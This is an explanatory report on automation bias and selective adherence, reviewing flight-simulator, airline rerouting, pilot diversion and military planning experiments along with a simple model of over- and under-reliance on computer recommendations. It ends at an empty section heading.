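# How automation bias and selective adherence to AI recommendations lead people to worse plans

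## How a computer's recommendation can spoil a plan

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation, or to take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself and despite available evidence to the contrary. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow recommendations that match one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and to discount those that do not. Psychologists measured automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s, and later researchers have reported it in medicine and military operations. Either tendency can leave people with a worse plan than they would have made by using the computer well, and sometimes worse than they would have made alone.

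Planning is choosing a course of action before acting. A planner sets constraints, generates options, compares them, commits to one and revises it. Software can take over any part of this work. It may propose a whole plan, such as a flight route or a course of treatment, or a single step, or only a prediction that the plan depends on, such as next month's demand for a product. In this report, an aid is any software that does this, and a recommendation is whatever it proposes. A person may accept, change or reject a recommendation, and changing or rejecting it is an override.

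Always accepting a computer's recommendations is risky, and so is always distrusting them, because they are often right but not always. People over-rely on a computer when they accept a recommendation that is worse than their own alternative, and under-rely on it when they reject one that is better. People with calibrated trust avoid both errors because they trust good recommendations and distrust bad ones. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe the two errors as opposite forms of miscalibrated trust and say that researchers do not fully understand why both are so common.

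### Planning as a part of agency

Computer scientists most often borrow their account of planning from the philosopher Bratman (1987), who treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go and which shape their later reasoning. His theory answers a problem with the standard picture of rational choice, in which an agent picks the available action with the highest expected utility. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that real agents, human or robot, need time to work out which action that is. The longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their starting assumptions.

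Plans limit how much people have to think. Someone who plans to attend a meeting this afternoon stops weighing other ways to spend the afternoon. She works out how to get there, drops options that would make her miss it, and arranges the rest of the day assuming she will attend. To limit her thinking in this way, the plan has to be consistent with her other plans and her beliefs. It also has to be fairly stable, since a plan she reconsidered every few minutes would save her no thought. It can be partial, leaving the route for later, but she must fill in the missing steps in time to carry it out, which Bratman and his co-authors call means-end coherence.

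They turned this into a design for an artificial agent, an early version of what is now called the belief-desire-intention model. The agent has beliefs about the world, desires for how it should be, and intentions organised into plans. One component proposes ways to complete a partial plan. For example, an agent that has decided to read a certain book today might borrow it from the library or buy it. Another component proposes options when circumstances change. A filter then removes options that clash with existing plans, and a deliberation process weighs the remaining options and forms a new intention. A separate mechanism reopens an existing plan when a clashing option meets certain conditions. If those conditions are too loose, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans no longer limit its deliberation, while conditions that are too strict stop it from reacting to unexpected events.

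An aid can do much of this work. It generates options, discards the infeasible ones and often ranks those that remain, leaving the person to weigh the result and notice when something needs a second look. Leaving the other work to the aid is not irrational on Bratman's theory. In a later essay, *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman stressed that people often decline to reconsider a plan out of habit, without deliberating, and that such habits can be reasonable. A habit of accepting recommendations might be reasonable on similar grounds, provided that the person still reconsiders when there is evidence against a particular recommendation.

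Samarth Swarup, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, applied the theory to the harms of AI. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, defines autonomous agency as the ability to choose one's own goals and make effective plans to achieve them. He then imagines an adversary that wants to reduce an agent's agency, and lists six ways to go about it:

- A1: prevent the agent's actions from succeeding, so that its plan fails.
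- A2: interfere with the planning process, so that the agent does not come up with effective plans.
- A3: steer the agent's desires and choice of goals towards those the adversary prefers.
- A4: convince the agent that what it desires is out of reach.
- A5: damage the way the agent forms beliefs, for example with misinformation.
- A6: change the environment so that only bad options remain.

Swarup holds that the same damage can occur without an adversary, and he lists automation bias and selective adherence among the unintended consequences of AI tools. Both, he writes, "result in suboptimal planning and thus are instances of A2." He does not develop the point or support it with an experiment, and one can dispute whether planning is the faculty that fails. But researchers can test the claim. If the two biases damage planning, people who show them should choose lower-quality plans, meaning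 plans that serve their stated goals less well by a measure fixed in advance, such as fuel burned, profit, an expert's score or the correct result.

### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, produced the best-known early evidence that an aid can make people's choices worse. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates, tested one at a time, used a computer that simulated the monitoring work of a commercial flight. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a moving target circle centred on the symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one of two buttons whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. The program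 produced 100 of these events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave directives on what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Failing to respond because the aid gave no prompt is an error of omission. Following a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary indications, is an error of commission.

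Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events on average. Students without it, facing the same six events, missed 0.18. The aided students also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and 23% of them obeyed all six. In percentages that is 41% against 3% for omissions, and 65% for commissions, the figures that appear in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of the published version of the study. (Skitka's own discussion credits the aided students with 65% accuracy on the unprompted events, but 2.44 misses out of six works out at 59%.)

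The students made errors by relying on the aid, even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events and gave correct directives 94% of the time, but on average they estimated both figures at about 82%.

The aid still helped on balance. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided group scored 83.03 and the unaided group 71.85, a gain of about eleven correct responses. On the other twelve events, by subtraction, the aided group scored 5.64 and the unaided group 11.83, a loss of about six. Part of that loss is built into the scoring, since a student who receives no directives cannot commit an error by obeying one. Still, a designer looking only at the totals would see a five-point improvement and miss the errors that came with the aid.

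The pilot studies involve decisions with more at stake than the undergraduates' button-pressing tasks. According to Aviation Today, pilots on simulated flights received a false engine-fire message after a reminder that five other indicators of fire were available to them. Virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised crews to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these crews, 75% complied, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

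Asking pilots what they saw may not settle how such errors happen. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots of highly automated aircraft were prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. The researchers found the link with felt accountability only in an after-the-fact analysis, so the pilots who felt accountable may have been the kind who check things anyway.

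In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two, and varied both the training and the display. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Neither having a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to every directive made a detectable difference. Telling participants that they must verify directives did not reliably help. Only training that explained the two kinds of error had an effect. It reduced commission errors from 3.84 under the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

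### Two claims under one name

Researchers use "automation bias" for two claims, and a study can support one while contradicting the other. The first is that people follow an automated aid's wrong advice despite having evidence against it. To test this, an experimenter needs a wrong recommendation, contrary evidence available to participants, and preferably a group working without the aid. The second is that people trust a machine more than they would trust a person who gave the same advice. This can be tested by giving all participants the same recommendation, but telling half that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a human expert.

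Suppose that 60% of participants follow a wrong recommendation, whether it is labelled as coming from a computer or a person. A researcher who defines automation bias as a preference for machines over people will report none, even though most participants adopted a bad plan that they had the means to reject. Following the wrong advice harms the plan, and Skitka, as well as Romeo and Conti, define automation bias as following wrong advice. A preference for machines may or may not contribute to the harm.

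Skitka's scenario studies come close to testing that preference, though they set a computer against gauges rather than a human adviser. The 200 students read about a conflict between the two in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant, and chose which to act on. For each choice, they were told how reliable both sources were, so they didn't have to look for contrary evidence. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft scenario, where both sources called for action, most students followed the more reliable one. In the car and power plant scenarios, where only one source called for action, students tended to act, sometimes on the less reliable source.

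Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had not looked at their gauges, rather than looking and dismissing what they saw. That seems plausible for the simulator, where the joystick task competed for attention. It is less clear that answers to a written scenario predict what people do in a cockpit with an alarm sounding. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They define weak automation bias as following an aid without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following it while aware of such evidence. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as an unwarranted transfer of trust.

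Both versions require contrary evidence to be available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments shows automation bias, but if the instruments give no sign of trouble, the pilot has made an ordinary mistake caused by a faulty aid. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors by people whose workload leaves them no reasonable chance to check. These conditions are hard to verify outside a laboratory, where investigators may know that an operator followed bad advice without knowing what else the operator could have seen in the time available.

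### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a recommendation when it matches what one already believes and overriding it when it doesn't. For example, a dispatcher who believes that the harbour road is always jammed might accept every suggested route that avoids it and override every route that uses it, whatever the traffic data show. Her belief makes her under-rely on the aid when the road is clear, because she rejects good routes, and over-rely on it when the alternative is worse, because she accepts the route she expected without checking it.

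Selective adherence resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support existing beliefs. Romeo and Conti note that confident users who understand little about AI may rely too much on models that reinforce their biases and too little on models that could correct them. To detect this, an experimenter has to hold the quality of the recommendation constant and vary only whether it fits the participant's belief. Ordinary records of accepted and rejected recommendations don't separate the effect of fit from the effect of quality.

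Giving weight to prior beliefs can be reasonable. If the dispatcher has driven the harbour road for twenty years, her doubts about a route may be the best evidence anyone has. She goes wrong when she relies on a belief that is a poor guide to whether the recommendation is good, such as a stereotype, or when she demands stronger proof for advice she dislikes than for advice she welcomes.

### What the two errors cost

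A simple model puts over-reliance and under-reliance on one scale. Let the aid's plan be good with probability p, and let the plan that the person would make alone be good with probability q, independently of the aid's. The person accepts good recommendations at rate a and bad recommendations at rate b. With probability p the aid's plan is good. The person then either accepts it and has a good plan, or rejects it and falls back on a plan that is good with probability q. With probability 1 − p the aid's plan is bad, and the person ends up with a good plan only by rejecting it and having a good one to put in its place. The probability Q that the final plan is good is therefore

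Q = p[a + (1 − a)q] + (1 − p)(1 − b)q.

Multiplying this out gives a form that is easier to read:

Q = q + p(1 − q)a − (1 − p)qb.

The formula starts with q, what the person achieves alone. Accepting good recommendations adds to q when the person would have been wrong, and accepting bad ones subtracts from it when the person would have been right. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the formula becomes Q = 0.60 + 0.32a − 0.12b.

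| How the person responds | a | b | Share of recommendations accepted | Chance of a good final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| Accepts 70% regardless of quality | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.74 |
| Always accepts | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accepts seven in eight good ones and no bad ones | 0.875 | 0 | 70% | 0.88 |
| Accepts all good ones and no bad ones | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.92 |

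Automation bias raises b. A person who accepts everything scores 0.12 below perfect discrimination, no better than the aid alone. Under-reliance lowers a, and a person who refuses everything scores 0.32 below perfect discrimination, so with an aid this good, refusing everything is the worse mistake. If the aid is weaker and p falls to 0.5, the formula becomes Q = 0.60 + 0.20a − 0.30b, and accepting everything is worse than ignoring the aid. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) likewise describes automation bias as degrading decisions in general through over-compliance, and algorithm aversion as degrading them through under-compliance.

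Under selective adherence, whether a planner accepts a recommendation depends on whether it fits what she already believes. Suppose that 70% of recommendations fit her beliefs, that this fit is unrelated to quality, and that she accepts only those. Then a and b are both 0.7, and her plans are good 74% of the time. She would have done better to accept everything. Whenever a and b are equal, Q lies between p and q, so overrides unrelated to quality can't produce better results than the better of the two planners would alone. Yet she looks like a careful reviewer because she rejects 30% of recommendations. Someone who rejected just as many, including every bad one, would have good plans 88% of the time. An organisation can't distinguish these two people by their overall acceptance rate, which is often the easiest thing for it to count.

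The formula also shows how well a person must tell good recommendations from bad ones to improve on an aid that is already better than she is. With the values in the table, Q exceeds 0.80 only if she rejects bad recommendations at more than 2.67 times the rate at which she rejects good ones. Skitka's aided students improved little on their aid. It performed correctly on 88 of 100 events, and they responded correctly to 88.67, about what they would have scored by always following it, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them throughout.

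Independence is a simplification, and probably an optimistic one. Problems that an aid gets wrong are often hard for people too, and both may be relying on the same faulty information. Suppose the person's own plan is still good 60% of the time overall, but 70% of the time when the aid's plan is good and only 20% of the time when it is bad. Perfect discrimination then produces a good plan 84% of the time instead of 92%, because a person who rejects the aid's bad plan seldom has a good one of her own. Seeing the recommendation first may also change the person's own plan, in which case q is no longer what she would have achieved alone. Real plans are also rarely just good or bad. For example, a route around a storm can be safe but burn more fuel than necessary.

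## Airline pilots rerouting around storms

Airliners rarely fly exactly their planned route. When storms grow where forecasters did not expect them, airports close, or passengers fall ill, the crew has to change the route in the air, in consultation with air traffic control and an airline dispatcher. A good new route avoids dangerous weather, saves fuel and time, and spares the passengers turbulence, but these goals often conflict. Rerouting therefore tests planning more fully than Skitka's simulator task, in which each event had one correct response.

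A computer can search far more routes than a crew can, but it may be brittle, working well in the situations its designers anticipated and failing in others. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe the usual safeguard, which is to keep a person "in the loop" to make the final decision. This only helps if the person can still recognise a poor recommendation after seeing it. The same researchers tested this with professional pilots and describe the experiment in detail in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994).

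### Three designs and four storms

The pilots used a program called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, which ran on two monitors. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the details of every leg, along with the arrival time, remaining fuel and distance for up to four routes. The researchers built three versions of the program, all with these displays, that gave different amounts of help in finding a route.

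In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigational fix after another, and the program filled in altitudes, fuel and times. In the constraints version, the pilot could also set maximum levels of turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a recommended route at the start of each problem, computed for no turbulence and no precipitation. The researchers told pilots using this version that they could accept the recommended route, keep the original one or develop their own.

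Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines took part. They averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version, trained each pilot for about an hour and a half, and gave everyone the same four problems in the same order. The pilots thought aloud as they worked. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group explored more than one kind of route in detail (for example, one north and one south of the storm), and how many chose what the computer favoured.

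| Problem | What the pilots did | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Explored more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Explored more than one kind of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| | Went north, as the computer recommended | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Explored more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
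| | Chose the computer's eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Explored more than one kind of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| | Went north, as the computer recommended | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### Two problems where the computer's route was good

In the first problem, a line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All thirty pilots went north of it. Eighteen of the twenty who could get a route from the computer flew that route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their routes chose a wider margin.

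Layton and colleagues trace this difference to a single fix on the northern side, where a pilot could either turn towards the destination or stay north for another leg. The sketching pilots had to pick the next leg themselves, so they zoomed in and saw how close the direct leg came to the forecast storm. That led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather, and showed no sign of asking that question.

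Nobody made a bad plan in this problem. The researchers considered both the computer's route and the wider ones reasonable, though two of the sketching pilots wasted some fuel by leaving the original route too late. But the recommendation had changed what the pilots thought about. Layton and colleagues admit that they made the same oversight when they prepared the problem. They had predicted in general terms that pilots with automatic recommendations would think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not notice that the prediction applied to this storm.

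The second problem is the best evidence that recommendations can improve a plan. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, met a solid line of storms. Going north was better because there were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but a southern detour was tempting because the southern part of the line looked smaller. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, and their routes used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as did nine of the ten in the constraints group. A chi-square test across the three groups gives p ≈ 0.044.

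Three of the ten sketching pilots never displayed the winds, which Layton and colleagues blame for part of the error. Lack of exploration doesn't fully explain it, since eight of the ten, including at least two of the four who went south, drew routes on both sides of the storm. Only three of the ten pilots in the constraints group displayed the winds, yet nearly all of the group ended up with the better route. When the recommendation is good, a planner can skip the check without ending up with a worse route, which is one reason the habit of skipping it is hard to notice.

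### The flight to San Antonio

The researchers designed the third problem so that the recommendation would be poor. The flight had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, two minutes earlier. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area ahead, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000 feet. The pilots could fly around the storms to the east or to the west, but both routes had problems.

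The computer's eastern route passed between two severe storm cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. If the forecast was exactly right, the flight would meet no turbulence or precipitation. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could grow and merge across the gap. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a narrow gap between storms as clear air.

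A better route ran to the west, but it involved some light turbulence and precipitation, so the program produced it only for pilots who relaxed the limits. With the strictest limits, which sound the most cautious, the program returned the riskier eastern route. Pilots in the automatic group saw the eastern route first because the program had used those limits, and they had to change the settings or draw their own route to find the western one.

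One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten in the constraints group and four of ten in the automatic group. Nobody flew any of these routes, so the claim that the eastern one was poor rests on the researchers' judgement. But they made that judgement before the experiment, when they picked this storm because the recommendation was bad. At least two of the pilots who chose the eastern route said in the debriefing that the western one was better.

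Some pilots avoided the eastern route but still had trouble finding a good one. One sketching pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Two others each tried six times before settling on a route.

### Rejecting a route on one criterion

The pilots who took the eastern route do not seem to have accepted the first route they saw. Records of what the pilots said and did show that nine of the ten in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. At least three of the four who took the recommended route must therefore have worked out an alternative first.

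Pilot A9, in the automatic group, first compared the computer's route with the original one, before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. He rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight. He went back to the eastern route and chose it, but in the debriefing he preferred the western one.

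Several others in the automatic group did much the same. They noted the computer's route, worked out a western one, rejected it because of the turbulence, and, seeing no other plausible option, took the computer's eastern route by default. Layton and colleagues compare this to elimination by aspects, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, in which people discard an option because it fails on one criterion instead of weighing all its pros and cons against those of the alternatives. The eastern route ran through a gap that might close between two severe storms, which is a much more serious problem than moderate turbulence. A pilot who had compared the two routes on both points would probably have gone west.

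A pilot could also fix the turbulence. C8, a pilot in the constraints group, asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, and the computer gave him the eastern one. He sketched a western route and, like A9, found moderate turbulence on it. He raised the altitude of the affected leg, looked for the cause of the turbulence, and spent a long time studying the weather trends and a second western route. He finally chose the first western route, knowing he might have to modify it as the weather developed. This fits Bratman and his co-authors' idea of a partial plan, which is settled enough to act on but open to revision.

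The program found the eastern route by excluding all forecast turbulence and precipitation, so checking the route against those forecasts could not expose its fault. Routes that pilots drew themselves might fail the same check. To find the fault, a pilot had to consider something the program left out, such as how far the storms might drift from their forecast positions. In Layton and colleagues' account, the pilots who accepted the eastern route showed no evidence of considering this, though they may have done so without saying it, since spoken records are incomplete.

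Pilots can make the same mistake without a recommendation. S6, the only sketching pilot who chose the eastern route, built it leg by leg. At each fix he considered only which next leg stayed farther from nearby storms. His early choices committed him to the east, and he never compared the entire eastern and western routes. He also used forecast weather for the first part of the flight, although the relevant display was current weather, which showed no storms in the area he was avoiding. In the debriefing he said the western route was clearly preferable.

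The computer probably changed what pilots did after rejecting a route, though it did not cause them to reject routes on a single criterion. Pilots who sketched their own routes had to draw another after rejecting one, and some did this repeatedly. Pilots in the automatic group already had a complete route on the screen, with its fuel and arrival time calculated, and could stop searching.

Layton and colleagues deny that these pilots blindly accepted the recommendation, and they consider "overreliance" too shallow a label to explain the choices or to help a designer prevent them. Their evidence supports the denial, but accepting the worse route was still over-reliance, however much thought went into it. Whether it was also automation bias is harder to say. All thirty pilots displayed the radar picture for this problem, so they had looked at the evidence against the eastern route. A pilot who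 looks at two storms without asking whether they might move has seen the evidence but not recognised it as a warning. This fits neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe.

### How strong the evidence is

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same thirty pilots, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment." The counts were four pilots and one, out of ten in each group. A difference at least this large would be quite common if the design had no effect (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p of about 0.30). If one more sketching pilot had gone east, the ratio would have been two to one. A chi-square test across all three groups, the kind that gave 0.044 for the second problem, also gives about 0.30.

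The evidence that the recommendation influenced pilots is stronger than this one comparison suggests. In the first problem, the differences in the chosen routes were significant at the 0.004 level, and the think-aloud records suggest a plausible mechanism, but that problem had no bad route. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a recommendation changes what pilots consider, but only weak evidence from these thirty pilots that it leads them into a dangerous plan.

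The problems came in a fixed order, so pilots in the automatic group had already seen two good recommendations when they reached the third problem. They may have trusted the third recommendation because of the first two, and a pilot who met the San Antonio storms first might have been more suspicious. The same would happen at an airline, where crews would get many good recommendations from such a program before it gave them a bad one. But the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a recommendation early from the effect of having learned to trust its source.

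The same group, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), ran what they call an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, reported in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. They wanted to find out when and how the computer's routes influenced the dispatchers' planning, for better or worse. Dispatchers plan routes for a living, at a desk with a computer, much like the participants in the experiment. In the United States, they also share legal responsibility for a flight with the captain. *Operational Perspective*, a presentation for the Airline Dispatchers Federation (Makings, 2022), cites federal rules that no flight may start without a dispatcher's authorisation, and that the dispatcher and captain may sign the release only if both believe the flight is safe.

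The 1997 *Brittleness* paper draws on both groups, 57 people in all. Smith, McCoy and Layton conclude that a recommendation that appears early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. The abstract does not include the size of this effect. Including dispatchers makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to pilots, but they used the same program and the same storms, so their results are weak evidence that it holds for other aids and other kinds of failure.

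The effect on assessment matters because pilots assess the situation before they compare routes. Without a recommendation, a pilot has to work out where the weather is, which way it is moving, and how far to trust the forecast. A recommended route lets the pilot skip to the easier question of whether that route is acceptable, which can leave the forecast unexamined.

### A later test with a closed airport

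In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) describe the flight-planning study as the work most closely related to theirs. Their experiment had 32 professional pilots choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. Each pilot sat at a flight simulator and used one of four versions of a tablet program, with eight pilots per version. The baseline version listed the nearby airports with their weather, runways and distances. The second also recommended up to three of them once an emergency occurred. The third gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight. The fourth combined the highlights during normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

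In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. The program, which did not consider traffic, recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Hanover was a poor choice because many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would divert there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the program ignored anything missing from its table. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations alone still chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight with the baseline version. The pilots were not short of time, so that can't explain the difference.

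Zhang and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.02 for this comparison, and the two-sided value is about 0.04. The estimated risk is six times as high with recommendations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the true ratio could be anything from no increase to a very large one. An exact test that combines this comparison with the earlier one, while keeping each study's pilots separate, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.01. This calculation is rough because the studies used different programs and different definitions of a poor choice, but it makes chance a less convincing explanation than it was for the San Antonio flight alone.

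The pilots' reasoning also resembled what Layton and colleagues had recorded. Seven of the eight pilots with the baseline version chose Berlin, and none of those with recommendations alone did. The three more advanced versions marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway condition harmless. Traffic at Hanover was a more serious problem, but the program did not display it. Four of the eight pilots who saw highlights but no recommendations also chose Hanover without considering the traffic, although this group's difference from the baseline was not significant.

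Only two of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations thought of the traffic. Both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, from the situation to a decision, and contrast it with backward reasoning, in which a pilot starts from the recommended answer and checks it against the data. Two pilots are too few to establish that forward reasoning led them to think of the traffic, since they may just have been more careful than the others.

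Recommendations made little difference in the other two scenarios, where the best answer was clear. When an engine failed, the program favoured Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, and all but two of the 32 pilots chose it. When a passenger had a heart attack, the program favoured Casablanca, and all but one pilot chose it. Nearly all the pilots who had no recommendation made the same choices.

### What a good recommendation is worth

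Taking recommendations away would also lead some pilots to choose worse routes, as the Oakland flight showed. With the automatic version, four fewer pilots in ten took the inefficient southern route on that flight, but three more in ten took the poor eastern route to San Antonio. If both mistakes were equally bad, pilots would do better with automatic recommendations as long as fewer than about 57% of problems resembled the San Antonio flight and the rest resembled the Oakland flight.

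The eastern route was the worse mistake because it risked taking an airliner into a severe thunderstorm, while the southern detour added eight minutes and used some extra fuel. If the eastern mistake is a hundred times as bad, the recommendations do more harm than good once problems like San Antonio make up more than about 1.3% of the total. An aid that is right on 98 flights in 100 could therefore leave an airline worse off, if crews accept its bad routes as often as these pilots did. The 1.3% figure is based on rates from only ten pilots per group, which could be well off.

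Mistakes are also hard to count when there is no agreed right answer, as in the fourth problem. Pilots flying from Albuquerque to New Orleans had to avoid a single storm near Dallas. The northern detour was slightly shorter, but the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots have a rule of thumb to pass upwind of thunderstorms. The southern detour used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer. Ten of the thirty pilots chose it, most of them in the groups without an automatic recommendation, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Layton and colleagues don't count these ten choices as wrong, as they would be if judged by fuel alone, because experienced pilots can reasonably differ over how much fuel a wider margin is worth. They argue that a planning aid should always let people build their own alternatives.

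Layton and colleagues also doubt that making people do more of the work is enough to prevent errors. The pilots who sketched routes had to stay involved throughout, yet they still overlooked headwinds and, in one case, chose the same poor route that the computer recommended. The researchers suggest instead that the program compute the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to choose between them, which would require looking at the weather. They had not tested this idea, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. Later researchers have tried asking people for their own plan before showing them a recommendation.

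## Military operators planning strikes and scheduling drones

Checking a recommendation takes time, so people in a hurry might accept more bad ones. The flight-planning experiments did not test this, since neither gave pilots the same problem under different deadlines. Military planners often have tight deadlines and get new orders partway through. M. L. Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated this kind of work in two experiments, varying the time pressure in one and the amount of automation in the other.

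### Matching missiles to missions

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings, 2009) describes the time-pressure experiment. Participants assigned a limited stock of missiles to a longer list of missions. Each pairing had to meet fixed technical requirements. Within those limits, participants tried to cover the most important missions, use the missiles most likely to succeed, and draw on ships due back in port soonest. They could build a plan by hand or generate one automatically. The automatic plan always met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best one available, as the experimenters told participants during training.

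Eighteen people took part, most of them MIT students, but software faults left usable data from only 16. Each person planned two strikes, in varying order. They had five minutes for each, but in one of the two, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to revise the plan.

Participants called up the automatic match more often under pressure. The researchers grouped sessions by whether participants called it up zero times, once, or at least twice, and estimated that pressure doubled the odds of a session falling in a higher group (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if 40% of people called up the match at least once without pressure, doubling the odds would raise that to about 57%.

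The plans did not get measurably worse under pressure. The researchers scored each plan from 0 to 100 for how well it covered the missions, weighted by priority, and for the quality of the pairings. The average scores, shown only in a graph, did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The researchers also checked the mouse records for changes of strategy. Three recurring sequences of actions accounted for about 85% of what participants did. In one, they browsed the options, selected one and made a match by hand. In another, they chose a criterion, called up the automatic match and evaluated the result. None of the three became significantly more or less common under pressure, though with 16 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate shift.

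Boussemart and colleagues suggest that scores may have held steady because the pressure was too mild to matter, or because the extra automation made up for it. Testing which explanation is right would require a group that worked under pressure without the automatic match.

Haste may not have caused the increase in calls. The new orders also gave participants a second problem to solve, and so a second occasion to use the match. No group received the same new orders with plenty of time left. It is unlikely that one scenario was simply harder, because the two conditions did not differ during the first three and a half minutes.

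Relying more on the aid under pressure can also be good planning. In the formula from the first section, pressure lowers q, the chance that the person's own plan is good. If the aid's plans are good 80% of the time, a fall in q from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the benefit of accepting good recommendations from 0.32 to 0.56 and reduces the downside of accepting bad ones from 0.12 to 0.06. A planner with ninety seconds left has less to lose by trusting the aid, because she would probably not have produced a good plan herself.

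The clearest mistakes in this experiment were failures to use the aid. Several participants realised afterwards that they should have called up the automatic match when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to use it because it was not optimal, and the experimenters thought these people coped worst with the new orders. The best score under pressure came from a participant who considered the automatic plan good enough, called it up after the change, and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

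*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) summarizes other research that links harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. The strike-planning experiment can't confirm this link because it counted how often people asked for a recommendation but didn't measure whether they accepted one that was worse than their own alternative. The automatic match also never broke the fixed requirements, so participants had no seriously wrong recommendation to catch.

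### Four aircraft and four kinds of help

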